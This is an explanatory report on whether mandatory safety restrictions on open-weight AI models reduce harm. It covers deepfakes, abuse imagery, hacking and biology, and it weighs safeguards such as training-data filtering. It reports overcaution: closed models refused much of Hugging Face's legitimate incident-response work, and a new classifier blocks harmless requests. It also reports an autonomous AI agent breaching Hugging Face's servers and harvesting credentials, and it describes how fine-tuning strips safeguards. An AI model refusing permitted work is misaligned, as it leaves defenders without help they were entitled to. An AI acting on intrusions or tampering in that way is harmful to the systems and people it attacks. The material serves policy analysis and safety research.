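# Would Mandatory Safety Restrictions on Open-Source AI Work? Release Rules Compared with User Awareness and Platform Defences

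## Open models and the points where harm can be stopped

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the capable ones in late 2026 are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Governments are therefore debating whether to restrict publication through required safeguards, licence terms, thresholds on training computation, testing, staged release, liability or export controls. Others would rather stop harm later, by relying on users to recognise fakes and scams and on social media platforms, download sites, app stores and payment firms to block it before it reaches people.

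The question became urgent in 2026 because open models, which anyone can download, were catching up with closed ones. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared their hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Meanwhile, the US government was weighing restrictions on Chinese open models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations opposed the restrictions in a letter, as Lawfare reported.

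### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A model's weights are numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model's outputs fit the examples in its training data. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power and money, but the result is a set of files, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Some models need specialised hardware, while others can run on a personal device.

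Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change what it does. A clinic might fine-tune a language model on medical notes so that its drafts follow the right form. The same technique lets somebody adapt an image model to one person's face and body, or undo the training that makes a language model decline dangerous requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

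The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface, while the developer of an open-weight model lets users download the weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the stricter term "open source" for models whose developers release the weights, source code, training data and documentation, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. People still disagree about which components a developer must include and whether a licence may forbid certain uses.

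Most of the leading models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the datasets and the training pipeline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point on behalf of Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM. The missing parts matter much more to a researcher who wants to audit or rebuild a model than to someone who wants to misuse one, since the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

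### What a closed provider can do after release

Every request to a closed model passes through systems its provider controls, so the provider can monitor how people use the model, ban users, and fix or withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company closed a cluster of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia, whose operators were promoting a self-described "expert community" called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI could not have stopped them this way if they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, because they would not have needed accounts.

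A dispute in June 2026 involved both repair and withdrawal. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners in cyber defence. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either version. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for every customer.

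The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that such a narrow finding did not justify a recall. It also says that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that staff can study and respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often, and that the company restored access on 1 July.

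None of this makes a closed model safe. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Its tests also found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, among them Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights. Withdrawing Fable did nothing about those. (The comparison bears on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.)

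A developer has far fewer ways to stop harm once it publishes a model's weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The other release, gpt-oss-120b, is an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from the model hub Hugging Face. If evaluators found a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the old copies would still work. The fix would help only where the people who build on the model, whom Tse and colleagues call "downstream developers", chose to install it. Filters outside the weights are no more reliable, because anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

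Releasing a model's weights is therefore permanent, while a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later. AISI counts this permanence among the advantages of open weights, since a business that builds on a downloaded model knows that no provider can change or retire it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public, so it also calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation.

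### From training to victim

Non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent) is a useful case because researchers have charted nearly every step involved. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) identify 11 kinds of technology that contribute to it, from training datasets to payment processors.

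Researchers have found pornography, non-consensual images or known child abuse material in general-purpose image collections used to train models, such as LAION-5B and ImageNet, and a model trained on such images can produce more of them. Training data also limits what a model can produce. DeepNude, a 2019 "undressing" app, could not generate images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. Before release, a developer can filter the data, test the model, build in safeguards or decide not to publish, and a government can require any of these.

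After a model is released, download sites host it and other people upload their own versions. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counts almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most of them on the site Civitai, with just under 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women, and the targets included both celebrities and Instagram users without a significant following. The sites' terms ostensibly prohibit such content. A site can delete a model, but each copy already downloaded can still produce an unlimited number of images, and many makers may never upload their models to a public site.

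Few abusers run a model themselves. They use "nudifier" apps, which can turn an uploaded yearbook photo into a fake nude within minutes. These apps need hosting, customers and a way to collect money, so app stores, search engines, advertising networks and payment companies can each refuse to serve them. Such tools don't need open weights, either. In December 2025, X users made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, a closed model, so restrictions on publishing weights would not have prevented this.

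Once the image spreads, a social media company can remove it, search for further copies or label it as synthetic, and US federal law requires platforms to take down images that victims report. Sites dedicated to this material have no interest in removing it. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) traces the best known of these, MrDeepFakes, to the creators of the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab, and reports that the site had more than a billion views by 2023.

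The last point where harm can be stopped is the person who receives the content, but how much that person can do depends on the kind of harm. Someone who gets a call in a relative's cloned voice may save their money by recognising the trick. A fake nude harms the woman it depicts even when viewers know it is fake, so they can report it or decline to share it but cannot undo the harm. Cyberattacks and biological attacks reach their targets without passing through a social platform.

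The measures under debate fall on this path as follows.

| Point on the path | Who can act there | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers, governments | Built-in safeguards, licence terms, compute thresholds, testing and approval, staged release, developer liability, export controls |
| Download site | Model hubs | Removing models, limiting who can download them |
| Tool built on the model | App stores, payment companies, search engines, advertising networks | Delisting apps, refusing payments and advertisements |
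| Platform where the output spreads | Social media companies | Removal, image matching, labels |
| Receiving end | Users, employers, operators of computer systems, health authorities | Awareness and training, cyber and biological defences |

Some entries fit more than one row. A developer writes a licence before release, but any effect it has is on people who have already downloaded the model. Liability works before release only if the prospect of a lawsuit changes what a developer publishes. Provenance marking uses labels, signed metadata or hidden watermarks to record how a piece of media was made. It needs a tool that adds the mark and a platform that reads it, and a person who runs an open-weight model locally can remove the mark.

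### Four questions and a formula

Judging whether a measure is effective means looking at its coverage, compliance and substitution, and at whether anyone has measured a fall in harm. Coverage is the share of harmful use that passes through the models, companies or channels the measure applies to. Compliance is the share of those covered who do what it asks. Substitution is harmful users switching to a model or channel that the measure does not reach.

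A release rule can fail even if everyone obeys it, because it may not cover the models that cause harm, or users may switch to models from elsewhere. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on internet policy, considered limits on publishing the weights of large general-purpose models. In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NTIA acknowledged that the models people use to make sexual deepfakes and child abuse images fall well below the proposed 10-billion-parameter threshold. It added that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not impose similar restrictions, because users could turn to foreign models.

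A simple piece of bookkeeping puts three of the four together:

share of harm prevented = coverage × compliance × (1 − substitution)

Substitution here means the share of blocked users who continue by another route. In an example with hypothetical numbers, a rule requires download sites to remove a certain class of model. The sites it covers account for 60% of harmful use, the sites that comply account for 90% of that share, and 80% of the users they turn away find the model elsewhere. Of every 100 harmful acts, removals would affect 54, but about 43 of those would still happen. The rule would therefore prevent about 11% of harmful acts (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2).

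Perfect compliance would raise the figure only to 12%. Cutting substitution from 80% to 50% would raise it to 27%. Two separate measures that each prevented 11% would together prevent about 20%, and probably less in practice, because people determined enough to get round one are likely to get round the other.

The formula is crude. It counts no gain when a user switches to a clumsier tool, although that user may do less damage. It also treats the three terms as independent, when strict rules on one hub may well send traffic to a lax one, and it leaves out drawbacks such as the legitimate uses that a measure blocks. A safeguard that developers install and users then remove should be counted under substitution, because the developers have complied fully and the harmful user has moved to an altered copy.

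Real cases seldom come with the numbers needed to judge whether a restriction reduced harm. In February 2018 Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a forum with more than 90,000 subscribers where people swapped celebrities' faces into pornography. Compliance was total because Reddit was enforcing its own rule. Ding and colleagues write that many members then moved to MrDeepFakes, but that does not establish what share moved. Judging the ban would require a count of images or victims before and after it, preferably compared with a similar community that was not banned. Tallies of deleted models and closed accounts measure effort rather than harm. Open weights make harm even harder to count, because users who leave a monitored service for a downloaded model no longer appear in the statistics.

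Some measures can only postpone harm. If a government keeps one powerful model off the download sites and a developer elsewhere publishes an equally powerful one six months later, the long-run share of harm prevented is close to zero, and the benefit is the six-month delay. To use invented numbers again, if the model would enable 20 successful attacks a month, the delay prevents 120. It prevents more if defenders use the time to repair the software that attackers would have exploited.

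## What open models are used for, harmful and beneficial

Delaying a model's release prevents little harm if the model wouldn't let attackers do anything new, so the value of any release restriction depends on this added risk, called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. The steps are adapted from computer security, where engineers describe the attacker and the existing defences before judging how serious a threat is.

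### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

One of the cases that Kapoor and colleagues work through is sexual imagery that somebody has altered to depict a real person without consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups making images of public figures or of people they know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
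3. Describe the existing defences. Social media companies can limit the spread of such images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns across platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In this case they do, because people can fine-tune them to depict a chosen person, and somebody with no expertise can then use the result.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Many image models run on a laptop or a phone, so keeping them out of circulation is not feasible, but a crackdown on models tailored to this purpose is.
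6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing those already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here. Using the same steps, they judged the marginal risk to be low, as of early 2024, for automated searches for security flaws in software. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use them too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using an open model to find flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

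They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. For instance, a researcher might show that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not check whether a web search turns up the same information. Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't show what risk releasing the model adds.

An open release may add a lot of risk compared with no release, but far less compared with a closed version whose safeguards are easy to get past. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

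In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also object that small increases in risk can add up to a large total even if each release looks acceptable by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model lets 5% more people carry out some attack than could do so before. After 15 releases, the number of capable attackers has doubled. Each release still looks acceptable because it is compared with what people could already do, including with earlier models.

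Even if a regulator fixed the baseline at a certain date and counted everything released since, blocking the fifteenth model would remove only that model's 5%. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one restriction would achieve, but police forces, hospitals and network operators have to cope with the cumulative total.

### Child sexual abuse images

Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are an observed harm, and the confirmed count is rising. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK-based organisation that monitors this material worldwide, confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). These figures exclude videos, which rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026).

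IWF analysts describe open-source systems as offenders' "tool of choice". The models run offline, accept any request and involve no company that might report the user. On the dark web forums they monitor, offenders warn each other against cloud services such as Grok Imagine because activity there could be traced, and some forums ban members who try them. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims.

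It is unknown how much of the growth comes from open models. The published counts do not separate images by the model that produced them, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It adds only that the wave of open video models in 2025 "may also have contributed" to the rise in videos. The foundation's evidence comes from its analysts' close observation of offender communities, whose members choose their tools for anonymity, whereas a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate is more likely to use an app.

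Report Remove, a UK service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves blocked, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed the images were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out that some of those fakes may have come from ordinary image editing.

### Deepfakes of real people

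OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months later, creating a rough natural experiment. OpenAI kept its weights private, filtered explicit images out of the training data and screened both requests and outputs. Stability AI published the weights of a model trained on loosely curated web images, along with a filter that users could easily switch off. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making such images.

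The two models also differed in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of openness. A closed model can produce the same abuse when its safeguards are weak, as Grok later did.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted almost 35,000 deepfake models. The researchers first collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. They then took 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open image model, from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads. They read each variant's name and description to judge whether its maker intended it to depict an identifiable person.

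About 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants did (810 of 10,991), and 29% of the Flux variants (1,271 of 4,358). Flux came out in August 2024, and uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month. Four-fifths of the celebrity models were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that change what a model produces without changing its original weights. Making one takes as few as 20 photographs and a good home computer. One user had posted 975 of the models.

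These are counts of tools, not of the images made with them. Hawkins and his co-authors generated no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody can see what people make at home. Not every deepfake is sexual, either. Uploaders had tagged about 15% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Those tags probably understate how many models were meant for sexual images, because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people and an accurate tag would risk getting the model removed.

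A blanket restriction would also cover the variants that did not target identifiable people. By the same figures, these were around 93% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 71% of the Flux variants.

Kamachee and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in video. They compared how often ten popular families of open video models turned up in explicit and non-explicit searches. On three explicit Reddit forums, Stable Video Diffusion and Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for about 86% of the hits. On Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's content to evade moderation, Wan 2.x made up 62% of the hits for explicit models and 41% of the hits for other models.

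The study covers only open models, so it cannot rank them against closed ones, and it uses explicit content in general as a proxy for non-consensual content. But if a handful of developers supply most of the base models, a rule aimed at those developers would cover most of what they publish next, though it would not affect Wan 2.x, which has already been released.

### Hacking

Most of the evidence on open models and cyberattacks is about what the models can do in tests. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises.

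The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. The model is given a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn it into a working attack. The benchmark has 41 such tasks, and the score reflects how far the model gets. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

The other exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the closed models' ExploitBench score alongside those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open model at hacking a month earlier.

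| Model | ExploitBench score | Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution | Average step reached in the network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US closed models | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded from that single success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, provided someone directs it and gives it a way in. They also noted that the exercise was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route to the goal.

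The institutes measured this gap with the closed models' system-level safeguards switched off, to test the models' full ability. An ordinary customer cannot switch those safeguards off. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. For a criminal, the relevant baseline is whatever help a closed model gives with its safeguards running, perhaps after some attempts at jailbreaking. The evaluation did not measure that help, so it shows how capable Kimi K3 is but not how much it adds to the danger.

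Criminal use of open models is harder to confirm. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI tools in their cyber operations. However, a company can analyse only the requests it receives, so such reports mostly describe misuse of closed models. A shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that criminals avoid open models.

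An intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard attribution can be. An autonomous AI agent carried out the attack, and at first the company could not tell whether the agent used an open model or a jailbroken closed one. OpenAI said that a combination of its own models had driven the incident, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released (Fortune, 2026). The attack therefore did not come from an open model or, apparently, from a criminal.

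### Biology

Biological misuse of open models is a projected harm. The evidence for it comes from tests and from reasoning about what later models might do, and no such attack is publicly known.

Kapoor et al. cite two 2024 studies, by Mouton et al. and Patwardhan et al., neither of which found that language models give people significantly more of the information needed for a biological attack than the internet does. Kapoor et al. add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker must still obtain materials and carry out the laboratory work.

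Those results are now old. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out, from their own tests, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with extra safeguards. This is a weaker finding than showing that the models would give such help. More reassuringly, they also report that OpenAI fine-tuned its open gpt-oss models adversarially, as a malicious user might, and found that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. That result applies to models from August 2025 and to the methods OpenAI tried.

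Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that sufficiently capable models could let someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. If he is right, even a small probability of such an attack could justify strong precautions, because a single success would do so much harm. But nobody has measured that probability, and the image counts and hacking scores cannot be used to estimate it.

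### Research, privacy, cost and competition

Some research is impossible without the weights. Scientists who study how a model's internal calculations lead to its answers need access to those calculations, and so do many of the researchers who test safeguards. Developers of closed models also regularly retire old ones, which can leave a scientist unable to repeat a published experiment. Kapoor and colleagues mention one project in which researchers used models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, because most closed models would have suppressed the toxic speech. Some research requires the training data as well as the weights, such as finding out whether a model exaggerates the biases in that data.

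Privacy is a more practical benefit. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patient notes or account records to another company.

Cost is another reason to use open models. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing today's leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads a finished model pays only to run or adapt it. Groups that could never train their own model can therefore afford projects such as a model for a minority language or one for drafting legal documents.

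Open weights can also increase competition among companies that build on AI models and make those companies less dependent on a single supplier. If thousands of products are built on one model, they share its flaws, much as computers around the world shared the Meltdown and Spectre weaknesses in Intel and ARM processors. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights increase competition in the chip market, which is highly concentrated. They also note that developers of open models generally do not see how people use their models, so they lose feedback that closed developers rely on to improve theirs.

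Most of these claims about use are inferred from what open weights allow people to do. Kapoor and colleagues call for research to test the benefits as well as the risks. Harms and benefits also have no common unit, so a count of abuse images cannot be subtracted from the value of a Welsh or Yoruba language model.

### How Hugging Face used an open model in its own defence

The July intrusion produced one concrete example of a benefit. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset, which exploited flaws in the company's processing system to run code on one of its servers. The AI agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events, and investigators had to work out which mattered.

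The investigators first tried closed models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said "refused a large part of that work".

The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own servers. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. None of the attack data or the credentials in it left the company's systems.

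This is a single case, reported by a company whose business is hosting open models. The company also said that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could meet part of the need by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But they would have to vet the teams before an attack, and the victim would still have to send its sensitive logs to another company.

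GLM-5.2 was good enough for this work, even though it was far behind the closed models at writing exploits. Reading a log is easier than breaking into a browser, and defenders often don't need the best model. But GLM-5.2 was also the most capable open model at hacking in June 2026. A rule that delayed the release of the leading open models by six months might have left Hugging Face's investigators with a weaker model.

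### Does openness favour defenders?

The industry letter against restrictions on open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, came eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft organised it, that Amazon and the Linux Foundation also signed, and that OpenAI joined later.

The letter's signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can be breached or misused and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They say that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", and that open weights let a broad community examine models, find their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They also defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a normal technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation.

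Amodei replied three days later on behalf of Anthropic, which had not signed. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to launch attacks. He proposed instead to keep powerful chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

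The two sides therefore disagree less than the publicity suggested. Both want open models to remain available, and Amodei accepts that they widen access and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

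Each side has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Their arguments need checking against the evidence, which differs by type of harm.

For sexual images, open models help the abuser more than the victim. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake gains nothing from being able to download the model that made it, and better detectors would not undo the harm.

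Harm and benefit are more evenly balanced in hacking, because finding a flaw is also the first step in repairing it. At Hugging Face, safeguards on closed models obstructed the defenders and an open model let them work, which supports the letter. Kimi K3's success on the simulated network is evidence against the letter's view. The networks the model could attack by itself are small and weakly defended, and their owners are probably the least able to run a large model or install fixes quickly. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to keep the advantage as long as they had better access to the best tools and invested in using them. A company with specialist staff can meet those conditions more easily than a dental practice can.

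In biology, Amodei's case rests on a plausible forecast that a pathogen could be made faster than a vaccine could be produced and distributed. The letter's argument that openness lets more people find flaws applies poorly here, because discovering how a model could help an attacker doesn't enable researchers to make people immune. Open models may speed up work on treatments, but those treatments would still have to be tested in trials and manufactured.

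Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, but tests like the one on Kimi K3 would settle only part of them. The institutes measured how far a model gets when it attacks. They did not test how much faster a defender with the same model finds and repairs the flaws.

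## Safeguards built into a model before release

Testing shows how dangerous a model is but does not make it safer. A stricter law could require that a model with published weights be unable to help with certain harms, however users modify it. Trained refusals and external filters do not meet that standard, because users who have the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without the filters. The developer would have to limit the model's capabilities before release.

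Researchers judge these safeguards by their tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to give the model the ability that the safeguard was meant to keep out. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it difficult. A law requiring that a model could never gain the ability would in effect ban publishing capable models. A workable law would have to specify a subject, an amount of further training and a test score that the model must stay below after that training.

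### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. If the developer first removes the documents on a dangerous subject, the model never learns that subject, so users have no hidden knowledge to recover later.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public test of this idea. The team, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word). They filtered the data for every model except one. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, and measured it with WMDP-Bio,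 a public multiple-choice exam.

The filter had two stages.

1. A large language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple text search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of documents passed this check and needed no further review.
2. A much smaller language model, which the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the flagged documents and rejected those it rated as too close to the subject.

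The text search takes so little computation that the second stage accounted for nearly all of the total, an estimated 0.83% of what training the model required. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document. This removed 8 to 9% of all documents, including a good deal of harmless science.

Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the exam, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, the team found no loss compared with the unfiltered model.

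They then tried to teach the knowledge back, using the same documents they had drawn the list of terms from. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

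That is a large improvement on a low base. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred can probably run thousands. They put more hope in the difficulty of getting the data. Building the WMDP exams and document collections cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder. This would presumably hinder novices most and state laboratories that already employ experts least.

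A filtered model can also use information it never learned if the prompt supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, as it might with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

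O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper can read it without the model's help. This is a fair point when the person needs a single fact, but it is weaker for a long project, where much of the skill lies in knowing what to look for. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, but as far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has directly tested whether large models also search a field better when they know it.

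The *Deep Ignorance* models were also small and deliberately basic, trained only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original exam. Some evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, but even the largest model was tiny by the standards of 2026.

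### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with much less effect. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. When neither model refused, their biology scores were about the same.

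The most likely explanation is that removing half the papers was not enough. Scientific papers repeat one another, so a model trained on half the papers on a subject will still be exposed to most of the important facts. The *Deep Ignorance* filter tried to remove all of them. This explanation is an inference, since neither team varied the amount removed to see where the effect begins. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and complain that developers rarely publish enough of them for a proper comparison.

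The same paper describes the worst-case tests mentioned in the previous section, in which gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's thresholds. The researchers simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. For biology, they trained the model further on specialist material and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text.

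The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability. A model rates "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one in-house biology test and lost on the others. Most of its improvement came from answering questions it had previously refused and from using a browser, which can retrieve information that a training-data filter has removed. The extra training in hacking made little difference. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

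OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. If anything, this comparison overstates how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same adversarial training.

These results supported OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, because even an expert team could not make the model dangerous enough to cross the threshold. But they reflect the model's limited capability and provide little evidence of strong safeguards. A developer with a more capable model can't count on the same result. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level, and write that safe releases will then probably need new methods, including ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model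 for certain tasks.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have worked for years on safeguards that can be built into a model before release. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that the attack progresses slowly. Others, known as unlearning methods, disrupt the internal signals that a finished model uses to process a dangerous subject.

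Safeguards built into a model before release have a poor record. Inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for several hundred fine-tuning steps and many fail within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues write that unlearning has tended to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it.

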